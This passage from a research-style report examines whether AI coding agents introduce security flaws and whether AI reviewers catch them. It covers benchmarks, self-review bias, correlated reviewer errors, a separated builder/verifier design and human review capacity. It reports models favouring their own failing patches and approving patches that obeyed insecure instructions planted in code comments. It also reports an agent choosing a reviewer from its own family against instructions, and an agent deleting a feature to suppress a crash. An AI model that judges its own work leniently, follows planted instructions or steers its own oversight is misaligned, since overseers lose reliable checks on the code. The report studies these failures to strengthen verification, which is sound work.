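Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to catch patches like this. It has 213 tasks from 32 projects, and in each task, the cause lies outside the functions named in the crash report. They moved old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the projects and rewrote the nearby code so that an agent could not reproduce a published fix from memory. On SEC-bench, 22% of Codex's patches had been nearly identical to the developers' patches.

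The researchers tested each patch with software that generates large numbers of inputs, some of which crashed the vulnerable program in new ways. A good patch had to stop all of those crashes, pass the project's own tests, and give the same results on harmless inputs as a reference patch that the researchers had checked by hand.

| Agent | Stops the original crash | Stops related crashes too | Also preserves other behaviour |
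|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

Testing only whether a patch stops the original crash can rank agents in the wrong order. GPT-5 stopped many more of the original crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash but produced slightly fewer good patches.

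The most common fault, a check that was too narrow, accounted for 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed further testing. Some agents made fixes that were too broad. In nDPI, a library that analyses network traffic, the agent Buttercup prevented a crash by deleting the code that extracted information about encrypted connections. This fix, the reverse of the printing example, removed the feature along with the danger. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's final score only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

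The tasks are harder than average because Shen and colleagues chose vulnerabilities whose cause was difficult to locate. A strict comparison with a reference patch could also reject a good alternative, so the researchers reviewed all 18 Codex patches that had failed only the output comparison. None of them had fixed the vulnerability. However, about 7% of the Codex patches that passed the tests still left part of the cause in place.

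PatchBench has no human score for comparison, but human fixes are not always right. While preparing the tasks, Shen and colleagues found patches that developers said fixed a vulnerability but that did not remove its cause, and they excluded those cases.

### What agents' real pull requests show

The experiments so far use tasks that researchers selected or altered, so they can't show how often agents introduce flaws in ordinary work. Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) studied ordinary work in *Trust but Verify?*, examining 4,022 pull requests by coding agents. They used a language model, supplemented by manual analysis, to look for "security smells", which are signs of risky practice, and found at least one in 38.9% of the pull requests.

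A smell is not necessarily something an attacker can exploit, so the 38.9% is not comparable with the SusVibes results, where a test demonstrates a specific flaw. About 82% of the smells concerned the supply chain, the outside code and tools a project depends on. Nearly all the critical ones were passwords or other credentials written directly into the code.

The study also shows how hard it is to assign blame. People work on agents' pull requests too, and they introduced 67.6% of the genuine leaked credentials. Automated and human review missed 81.1% of these credentials before the code was merged.

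*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of 200 vibe-coded applications. But whole applications have many more places for a flaw than single changes do, and beginners may have built some of them without any review. Without an audit of similar applications written by people, we can't tell how much of the problem comes from the agents.

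A fair comparison would give people and agents the same ordinary feature requests in the same codebases, then look for flaws of every kind in their first attempts. None of these studies does that. Even if agents were as careful as people, the number of flaws would depend on how much code they write. If the rate of flaws per line stayed the same, the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer at Anthropic would mean eight times as many flaws to find.

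## Can the system that wrote a change also check it?

Having an agent review its own change takes the least extra work, because it has already read the relevant code. But the agent that added printing to the file-sharing service left out the ownership check, and if the company asks it to test and review its own work, it could miss the flaw for three reasons. It might judge the code too kindly because it has just written it. It might have misread the request as letting anyone print any document, so the code looks correct. Or it might know the rule but never think to try printing Alice's document from Bob's account.

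A new conversation, with no record of the earlier work, may remove the model's favouritism towards its own code and prompt new ideas for tests. But it can't correct a false belief that the model learned in training. A model from another company can correct the error, but only if it doesn't share the belief.

### Going easy on one's own work

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured favouritism by showing ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same work at different points in a conversation. In one experiment, a model wrote a patch for a SWE-bench task and rated how likely it was to be correct. It gave the rating either in the same response as the patch or in a later reply, when the user asked for it. For comparison, the user presented the patch in a new conversation and asked for a rating there. The project's tests determined whether the patch worked.

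The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect ratings score 1 and random ones about 0.5. For example, if two working patches get ratings of 9 and 7 and two failing ones get 8 and 3, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

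When GPT-5 rated its own patches, AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated its earlier reply, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. The chance of ranking a failing patch above a working one therefore rose from about 1% to 11%, mostly because GPT-5 gave higher ratings to failing patches, which are the ones a reviewer needs to catch. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same model's patches in the same formats, AUROC stayed at 0.99, so the format alone can't explain the drop. These figures cover only GPT-5's patches. All ten models showed the bias on some kinds of task, but not on every kind.

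The bias also affected security decisions. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code, disguised as instructions from the maintainers to use insecure practices. They kept the patches in which a model had followed these instructions, then asked the model whether to approve them. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch when it was presented as the model's own work. Letting a model reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

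Telling a model who had written the patch made little difference, typically less than half a point out of ten. The bias came from seeing the patch in the conversation as the model's own reply, so a company can avoid much of it by copying the patch into a new conversation. The bias was much weaker on other authors' patches, so a company that tests its reviewer only on a stored set of those may never notice the problem. The experiments used short conversations and models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how large the effect is after a newer agent has worked for hours.

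*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found a much smaller benefit from starting a new conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 looked for errors planted in its own code and documents, either in the original session or in a new one. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were right, was 27.1% in the original session and 28.6% in the new one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The reviewer in the new session didn't see the original request, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

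Another study found no detectable favouritism. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested four mid-tier models, which wrote texts under rules such as using only capital letters. A program identified drafts that broke a rule and edits that fixed them. The model that had written the draft then decided whether to accept the edit, as did a different model in a new conversation. Across 85 comparisons, the models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so the study could have missed a small self-preference.

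The two results are compatible because Guey and Bougault's models only had to accept a ready-made correction, while Khullar's models had to detect that something was wrong. The text rules were also simpler than a software project. The comparison models came from other families, and some of those families rejected far more edits than others.

Coding agents don't seem to favour code because it carries their company's name. In an experiment described in *The Quiet Bundling*, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex graded 25 pieces of Python code with randomly assigned author labels. Neither gave meaningfully higher grades to code labelled as its own company's. This fits Khullar and colleagues' finding that labels matter little, but the experiment didn't test how the agents grade code they actually wrote.

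Models are also poor at recognising their own code when asked. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) gave five models solutions to short Python problems and asked each model whether it had written them. The models scored between 49% and 58%, where guessing would score 50%. When they had to pick their own solution from a pair, most tended to claim the longer one. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly preferred its own solutions when judging quality, and this preference disappeared once the researchers renamed the variables and removed comments and other documentation.

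Agents did show favouritism when choosing a judge. In *The Quiet Bundling*, Claude Code appointed a Claude model as judge 92% of the time even when the prompt recommended a competitor. The same model without the Claude Code harness did so 7% of the time. An agent that sets up its own review process may therefore choose a reviewer from its own model family, so it matters more whether related models make the same mistakes.

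### Sharing the same misreading

A reviewer checking a program has to work out what it should do, much as its author did, and may go wrong at the same point. The classic experiment on shared mistakes, Knight and Leveson's 1986 *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, involved human programmers. It examined a method for making critical software more reliable, in which several people write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and a majority vote decides the output. Calculations of the method's benefits assumed that the versions would fail independently.

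Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile program, which had to analyse radar points and decide whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other and required each program to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

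Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 130 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which isn't always true when a computer rounds numbers. Others, checking whether three points lay on a line, handled only one of the two possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which earlier users had helped to correct. They thought some parts of the problem might be harder, so that different people made the same mistakes there. They cautioned that they had tested only one application, and that the method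 could still improve reliability, though by less than the theory predicted.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI, using five harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the million-test run, two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, when 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Using a different company's agent often didn't help. Of 158 pairs of failing programs from different harnesses, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

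Many of these failures came from a single mistake in geometry. The specification asked whether three points could fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. If the points lie almost on a line, that circle is enormous, but one about as wide as the distance between the two outer points can contain all three.

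Even so, voting helped. Single programs failed 387 tests on average, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed 131. The vote removed mistakes that only one of the three had made, but kept any mistake that two of them shared. The researchers used only one specification and ran each combination of harness, model and language once, so the exact numbers could change in another run.

### How often do two checkers miss the same flaw?

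Suppose one checker misses a share m₁ of flaws and another misses a share m₂. If their misses are independent, they both miss m₁m₂ of the flaws. If they tend to miss the same ones, the joint rate is higher:

joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

Here r is the correlation between the two checkers' misses. It is 0 if one checker missing a flaw doesn't change the chance that the other misses it too, and 1 if they miss exactly the same flaws.

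The formula follows from the definition of correlation. Let X₁ be 1 when the first checker misses a flaw and 0 when it catches it, and define X₂ the same way for the second. The product X₁X₂ is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance of X₁ and X₂ is the joint miss rate minus m₁m₂. The correlation r is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, √(m₁(1 − m₁)) and √(m₂(1 − m₂)). Solving for the joint miss rate gives the formula. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) also uses it to study AI reviewers.

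If each checker misses 20% of flaws, the correlation has a large effect:

| Correlation r | Flaws that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

Suppose 1% of an agent's changes contain a harmful flaw, and each of two checkers misses 20% of those flaws. If the checkers' misses are independent, 4 in every 10,000 changes will be harmful and pass both checks. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the number rises to 12. A 90% chance of making a thousand changes without hidden damage requires a rate of about 1 in 10,000.

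A real pair of agents came close to this example. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), two agents with error rates of 19.3% and 19.7% sorted 82,332 cases in a triage task. Both were wrong in 13.4% of cases, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors had been independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.61. The task was not code review, so we can't infer r for coding agents from these numbers.

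Each additional reviewer of the same kind adds less than the last. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies a formula from survey sampling, in which n reviewers are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the correlation between any two of them. If r is 0.5, nine reviewers are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of reviewers is worth more than 2. The formula describes how much information the average of their opinions contains, not the probability that all nine miss a particular flaw.

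There is good evidence that different companies' models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if different companies had made them.

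Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The 60% counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a value of r. But the agreement shows how a reviewer can approve a mistake. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, a wrong answer counted as right whenever both models had given it. This tended to inflate the scores of models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company.

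Choosing a reviewer from another family may reduce r without preventing many shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge true and false statements, and trained simple classifiers to read the judgements from the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

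The formula helps explain why. If two related checkers each miss 20% of flaws and have a correlation of 0.5, 12% of flaws get past both. If the company replaces one with an outside model that has a correlation of only 0.3 but misses 30% of flaws, 11.5% still get past both, which is almost the same as before. A less similar reviewer is useful only if it is also good at finding flaws.

### Testing only what the author thought of

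An agent can write correct code, judge it fairly and still produce weak tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) calls this incomplete self-evidence. The agent understands the specification but tests only the behaviour it had in mind. The first version works, but a later change can break an untested part without any test failing.

Sion and April describe four gaps between what people want and what software does in use:

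| Gap | What may differ | How to deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What people want and the written specification | People approve what the system must show before release |
| Conformance | The specification and the program | An independent verifier checks the program |
| Evaluation | The specification and the tests the builder can see | The verifier keeps its own tests hidden from the builder |
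| Model | The conditions assumed in development and those in real use | The company watches the system after release and updates its assumptions |

In the last row, "model" means a description of the operating environment, not an AI model. The printing feature lacked an ownership check because of a requirement gap, since nobody had written down who could print. A verifier can flag such a gap, but a person has to decide how to fill it.

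One proposed system separates the builder, which writes the program and its tests, from the verifier, which checks the program without seeing the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests. The verifier doesn't repair the code, since that would make it a second builder. When it finds a fault, it sends back the rule the program broke and an input that causes the fault. It withholds the test itself so the builder can't tailor the code to it. The builder's software must not be able to configure or stop the verifier, and nobody should reward the verifier for approving changes.

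The verifier first writes tests from the specification alone, so the code can't influence its idea of what is correct. Once those tests are frozen, it reads the code and adds tests for weaknesses it finds. It can also use mutation testing to find gaps in the existing tests.

A person approves a "Verification Contract" that lists what the evidence must show before any code exists. In one example, which closely resembles the file-sharing service, the contract requires that no request by one user return another user's document, whether by opening, listing, searching, paging or exporting. It also records as an open question whether an administrator may read everything. At the end, a person reads a report on what the verifier confirmed and could not check, then decides whether to release the software.

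Sion and April tested separating the builder from the verifier, but not the contracts or reports. They used three small services, one for documents and payments, one for room booking and one for equipment loans, each with ten written requirements. Two other AI models had written the booking and loans services, including their planted faults. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. All 15 final programs passed the hidden tests, so there were no natural faults to find. The researchers instead measured how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests could detect. Every planted fault passed the basic tests that the builder had received.

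| Author of the tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | All 46 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder (Sonnet 5.5) | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| New Sonnet session, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| New Sonnet session, specification and code | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| New Sonnet session, both phases | 92.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, both phases | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

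With both phases, the new Sonnet session detected 11 faults at a higher rate than the builder's tests did, 1 at a lower rate, and 34 at the same rate (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons). Most of the benefit came from the tests the session wrote before it saw the code.

The payment service used keys to recognise repeated requests, so that a user who retried a payment wouldn't pay twice. The keys had to belong to the user, not to a single login session. The builder implemented this correctly every time but never tested it, so its tests missed every planted fault that tied these keys, or similar markers used for paging through results, to a login session. The new Sonnet session caught these faults in 6 of 10 cases.

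Some of the improvement may have come from extra work. The two-phase verifier used about 126,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) per run on top of what the builder used, and no condition gave the builder the same budget for a second round of tests. The experiment therefore shows that a separate checking session can help, but not how much of the gain came from the separation.

The experiment also provides little evidence about shared misreadings, because the builder had understood the precise specifications and written correct programs. A second company's model might still help when the first has misunderstood the task, even though GPT-5.5 didn't improve on the builder's tests here. GPT-5.5 also used only about 70,000 tokens, and the experiment can't separate the effect of changing companies from a difference in ability.

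The verifiers also made mistakes, and between 0.7% and 2.3% of their tests checked for behaviour that the specification didn't require. A bug in the researchers' test software caused many more false alarms by running some valid tests without their inputs. Fixing it hardly changed the main results, but the two-phase Sonnet tests would still have blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs from release. A team that let agents release code whenever all tests passed would need a person, or some other trusted process, to decide whether the test or the code was wrong when a test failed.

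### When does another company's model help?

Song's experiment gives the clearest case for adding a second model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items, ten each of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and each item contained five planted errors. Two new Claude sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one Claude session and one GPT-5.4 session together found 56.7%.

But GPT-5.4 was also the stronger reviewer in some respects. On the items where they could be compared, two GPT-5.4 sessions found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On code alone, a new Claude session had the best F1 score, at 40.7% to GPT-5.4's 37.2%, but GPT-5.4 did better on tutorials.

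The measured gain from mixing models may be unreliable. All the items were in Korean, and a program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors partly by looking for Korean keywords. In the main comparison, 20 of the 30 reviews in the first set of Claude sessions were in English, so the program may have missed correct findings. Nobody checked its matches by hand, and the original Claude outputs no longer exist. Results also varied considerably between runs.

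Smaller studies have similar trouble separating a model's contribution from other differences. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), reviewers from two model families examined the same commit, and each found defects the other missed. But only one reviewer could run the code, and it used about twice as many tokens. Without repeated reviews by the same model, there is no way to tell how many of the differences in findings would have appeared anyway. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) used AI critics to strengthen tests and traced part of the difference between two setups to operational failures in one of them, such as cut-off output.

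Another option is to have the same model put more effort into the review. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed patches for Django, including wrong ones that looked plausible. All three accepted fewer wrong patches when set to work harder. Even then, they wrongly accepted far more patches than they wrongly rejected, though unusually strict tests may explain part of the difference.

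A second model is most likely to help when it knows something that the first doesn't. Zietsman (2026) tested this on a few functions with planted mistakes, without giving the reviewers a specification. One function calculated how much reserve fuel an aircraft must carry, but swapped the rules for jet and piston aircraft. Claude said the wrong values were correct in all five of its reviews, while Gemini caught the mistake in all five of its own. Another function broke a rule about medical diagnosis codes, and all four reviewing systems missed it every time. Zietsman used very few mistakes and chose them to test this idea, so the results show what can happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

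Both of those rules were public, so a model could have learned them in training. A company's private rules, such as whether support staff may print customers' documents, may not be in any model's training data. If such a rule can't be inferred from the code either, adding reviewers won't reveal it until somebody writes it down.

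## Can other reviewers, human or AI, catch what the author missed?

Every reviewer may miss a flaw that depends on a company's unwritten rule, but many flaws can be found without private knowledge. A reviewer who reads enough of the surrounding code and reasons about it correctly can find them before the change is merged. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how often AI reviewers find such flaws in real code. Their benchmark, SecPRBench, consists of 265 past changes to nine widely used systems, including the browser Firefox, the encryption library OpenSSL and V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome. Nearly all of the changes introduced a vulnerability, and the projects merged them all before anyone reported the flaws. Among the eight models tested, the best found 78.1% of the flaws and the worst found 32.5%.

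### Tracing a flaw to the change that caused it

Public security records usually name the change that fixed a flaw, not the one that introduced it. Yang and colleagues used an AI agent to search the project's history for the change suspected of introducing each flaw. To test each suspected change, they ran the same attack on three versions of the program: one from just before the change, one from just after it, and one that combined the change with the later fix. The change passed the test only if the attack worked on the second version and failed on the other two.

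Automatic checks, mostly of this kind, settled 217 cases, and people decided the other 48. Some of those 48 flaws depend on timing. In one Firefox case, one part of the browser could rewrite text while another part was reading it. A test run showed no error, so people had to compare the code with the later fix. Seven cases are failed repairs rather than new flaws. In the database program SQLite, for example, a repair checked for a 30-byte file header when the header needed 46 bytes, so the program could still read past the end of the data.

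The reviewing agent gets the change, its commit message and the rest of the codebase, but no project history, web access or hint about the flaw. It returns a list of findings. To earn credit, a finding must explain what triggers the failure, which operation becomes unsafe and which security condition the code violates, not just point to the right line.

Claude Opus 5.5 graded the reports. For each flaw, it wrote three to six criteria that set the flaw apart from similar bugs, then compared the findings with those criteria and with the code. Opus 5.5 was also one of the eight reviewers, so it might have favoured its own reports. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same reports, the two judges agreed on 96.9% of those that contained any findings, and their totals for Opus differed by only one flaw. Both judges are Claude models, so the researchers also checked 50 verdicts by hand. They confirmed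 all 25 sampled agreements and sided with Opus in 21 of 25 disagreements.

### A flaw in code that nobody edited

Wasmtime, another of the nine systems, runs programs in the WebAssembly format inside a sandbox, a barrier that should keep them away from everything else on the computer. These programs keep references in numbered tables. A program can define its own tables and import others. Wasmtime has two ways of numbering them, one that counts every table the program can use and one that counts only the tables it defines itself. For a program with one imported table and two of its own, the numbers would be:

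| Table | Counting every table | Counting only the program's own |
|---|---|---|
| A (imported) | 0 | none |
| B (own) | 1 | 0 |
| C (own) | 2 | 1 |

A change to the function that fills tables made it take the second kind of number, but Winch, one of Wasmtime's compilers, still supplied the first kind. If the program in this example tried to fill table A, Winch would pass 0, and the function would fill table B instead.

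Nobody had edited Winch, so the faulty call does not appear in the change. A reviewer has to notice that the meaning of a number has changed, then search the codebase for all the code that supplies it. A finding that only warns that the number might be out of range earns no credit. A range check would not catch this bug, because 0 is valid under both schemes.

### What the models found and missed

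Yang and colleagues also had the agents review a version of each of the 265 changes that included the later fix. The third column below shows how often an agent still reported something in the fixed version.

| Model | Flaws found | Repaired versions with at least one finding | Estimated cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 92.5% | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | 82.6% | $0.60 |
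| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 97.4% | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 85.3% | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 92.8% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 59.6% | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% | 63.4% | $0.02 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 75.8% | $3.33 |

The top four models don't differ significantly from each other. They lead the bottom four mainly because they find more of the harder flaws. Of the flaws that only one to three of the other seven models found, the top four each found about half, while the bottom four each found between 5% and 19%.

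The projects had let all of these changes through, whatever mix of human review, testing and automated tools they used. An AI reviewer that finds three quarters of them would have been a large improvement, and Opus 5.5 took under two minutes for each. This doesn't show that AI reviewers are better than people, because the benchmark leaves out every flaw that human reviewers caught before merging, so people score zero on it by design. It also leaves out flaws that nobody has discovered yet, which may be harder to find.

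Some models' training data may also have included information about these flaws. The training data of Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 run to June 2026, the month of the latest fixes in the benchmark. Yang and colleagues could compare five other models' results on flaws fixed before and after their training data ended. Four did 6 to 10 percentage points worse on flaws fixed afterward, and one did slightly better, but none of these differences was statistically clear.

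Newer models are improving quickly. With the same harness and settings, GPT-5.6 Sol missed 117 of 265 flaws, and GPT-6 Sol found 58 of those 117. But a second reviewer can add very little. GPT-6 Sol missed 63 flaws, and GPT-5.6 Sol also missed 59 of them, about twice the 28 expected if their misses were independent. In the formula for two checkers, that is a correlation of about 0.56. A company already using GPT-6 Sol would have caught only four more flaws by adding GPT-5.6 Sol.

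Combining models from different companies helps more, up to a point. Grok, GPT-6 Sol and GLM together found 238 of the 265 flaws, but adding the other five models raised the total only to 242. All eight missed the remaining 23. If the models' misses had been independent, there would have been only about a 5% chance that all eight would miss even one flaw in common. Yang and colleagues can't tell whether the 23 were difficult to find, the models had learned to overlook the same things, or the grading was too strict.

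In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in the file that contained the flaw but described the wrong problem. In another 22%, it opened the right file and reported nothing. In one case, a nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a request pointing to memory that the program could release and then go on using. All eight models reported something in the right file, but four described nearly the opposite problem, memory that the program never released, and the three GPT models called it a logic error. A programmer who believed the first diagnosis would look for a missing release.

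A wrong diagnosis might still lead a person to look at the file and spot the real flaw. But the agents also reported something in those files in about three quarters of their reviews of the repaired versions, so a finding in a file is weak evidence that the file contains the flaw.

The models found 52% of logic errors on average, compared with 73% of memory errors. They found 70% of flaws whose explanation involved one file, but 39% of those whose explanation involved five or more. The missing ownership check on printing in the file-sharing service would count as a logic error, though an easy one to trace.

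If 1% of an agent's changes contained a vulnerability, and those vulnerabilities were as hard to find as these, a reviewer as good as Grok 4.6 would miss about 22 vulnerable changes in every 10,000 changes, and all eight models together would miss about 9. The target for a thousand unsupervised changes was about 1 faulty change in 10,000, including ordinary bugs.

### Somebody has to read the findings

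The top four models reported at least one problem in 83% to 97% of the repaired versions, so a company couldn't just block every change that drew a finding. Some of these findings may describe other real flaws, but Yang and colleagues did not check, so the number of false alarms is unknown. Each finding also takes time to read, and reading only the first in each report would reveal roughly half of the 265 flaws, even with the best models.

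Two harnesses designed for security review had opposite effects on the share of flaws found, and both raised costs. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's share by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because it more often reported nothing, and it cost about five times as much. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Claude Opus 5.5's share from 73.8% to 81.5% on the 260 changes it finished reviewing. It found six of the flaws that all eight models had missed without it. But it cost about ten times as much and gave reviewers more to read, with 8.4 findings per change instead of 2.5. The reports that caught those six flaws each contained between 14 and 32 findings. Because the prompts and budgets differed, the results can't show which part of each harness made the difference.

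On the repaired versions, Opus 5.5 averaged 2.2 findings per change by itself and 6.2 in the Defending Code harness. If a team made 1,000 changes a month, ten of them vulnerable, Opus alone would catch about seven of the ten flaws and, at those rates, produce about 2,200 findings. The harness would catch about eight and produce about 6,200, so somebody would have to read about 4,000 more findings to catch roughly one more flaw. Ordinary changes might draw fewer findings than the tested ones, which all touch security-sensitive code. A second agent could sort the findings first, but it could also throw out the correct one.

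### Do people have time to review it all?

In practice, people do much of this reviewing. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom answered every question. The sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and so benefits if companies see review as a problem. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% of respondents called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

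Kerner reports that 47% of survey respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, despite the risks of bias and shared mistakes. Most seem to do this in addition to human review, since 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. A reviewer who considered only the intent of the printing change would have approved it, because wanting to print a document with wide margins is reasonable.

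Records of actual work give a more encouraging picture of human reviewers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering teams' activity, to compare firms that adopted coding agents at different times. It treats firms that adopted late or not at all as a guide to what would have happened without agents. In the paper's August version, which covers 718 firms, agents raised lines of code written by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the number of finished tasks did not rise significantly.

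An updated version from November covers 655 firms and runs to August 2026. The software developer Chris Woodruff summarised its results in a blog post. These are the estimated effects of adopting agents, as Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | +13.7%, borderline significance |
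| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Review comments per change | +38.6% |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

Woodruff had argued only days earlier that most teams respond to the surge in code by approving it without much thought, but he withdrew that claim after seeing these results. Longer reviews with more comments suggest that people at these firms were reading carefully, and the steady number of bug reports suggests that they caught much of what was wrong. Woodruff cautions that firms that pay to track their engineering work may be more disciplined than most, and that the paper has no data on outages or other incidents. Bug reports are a particularly poor measure of security, because customers who can print their own documents have no reason to report that they could also print someone else's.

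Reviews may take longer because the code needs more correction. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) reports that in Chen and Stratton's data, reviewers asked for nearly twice as many changes per pull request, while the size of pull requests stayed flat. But some firms may have tightened their approval rules after outages, which would have a similar effect. In the LeadDev survey, 67% of respondents said pull requests had grown, which would be a different explanation for longer reviews. Those answers are impressions from a different group of companies, so the Jellyfish records are better evidence on this point.

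Companies can't easily fix the review bottleneck by hiring, because a good reviewer has to know the code. In the November data, 82.8% of reviews came from somebody already familiar with the code, compared with the 17.2% expected if firms had picked reviewers at random. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton about a project where only one senior colleague could approve changes, and that colleague looked at the junior's work about once a week.

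People usually learn a codebase by working on it. If agents write most of the code, fewer people may know it well enough to review it. Only 18% of LeadDev's respondents said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system.

By contrast, *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) found that reviews in open-source projects became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived. The study followed 669 developers in 103 GitHub projects. The same change occurred among 228 developers in projects without agent activity, so Awan attributes it to wider trends in software development. Agents may not have caused the change, but they are submitting code to projects where review has become less thorough.

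### Security-related changes get slower reviews

Reviewers who are short of time could concentrate on the riskiest changes, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents in popular GitHub projects. They searched the titles and descriptions for words such as "password" and "vulnerability", read the matches, and identified 1,293 pull requests whose main purpose was security. The median time before somebody merged or rejected these was 3.92 hours, compared with 0.11 hours (less than seven minutes) for the agents' other pull requests.

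These times include waiting as well as reading, so the longer ones don't prove that anyone inspected the code more closely. The mix of agents may also explain part of the gap. Security accounted for 14.6% of Claude Code's pull requests but only 1.3% of those by OpenAI's Codex, so any difference in how fast people handle the two agents' work would affect the comparison. Very short times are easier to interpret, because nobody can study a large change and the code around it in seven minutes. But some of these changes were probably tiny, and the person who closed a pull request may have been watching the agent work.

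The greater problem is that a change can affect security without mentioning it. A pull request titled "Print documents with wide margins" contains none of the search terms Siddiq and colleagues used, so they would have counted it among the non-security pull requests. People closed half of those within seven minutes. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

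### When AI reviews AI

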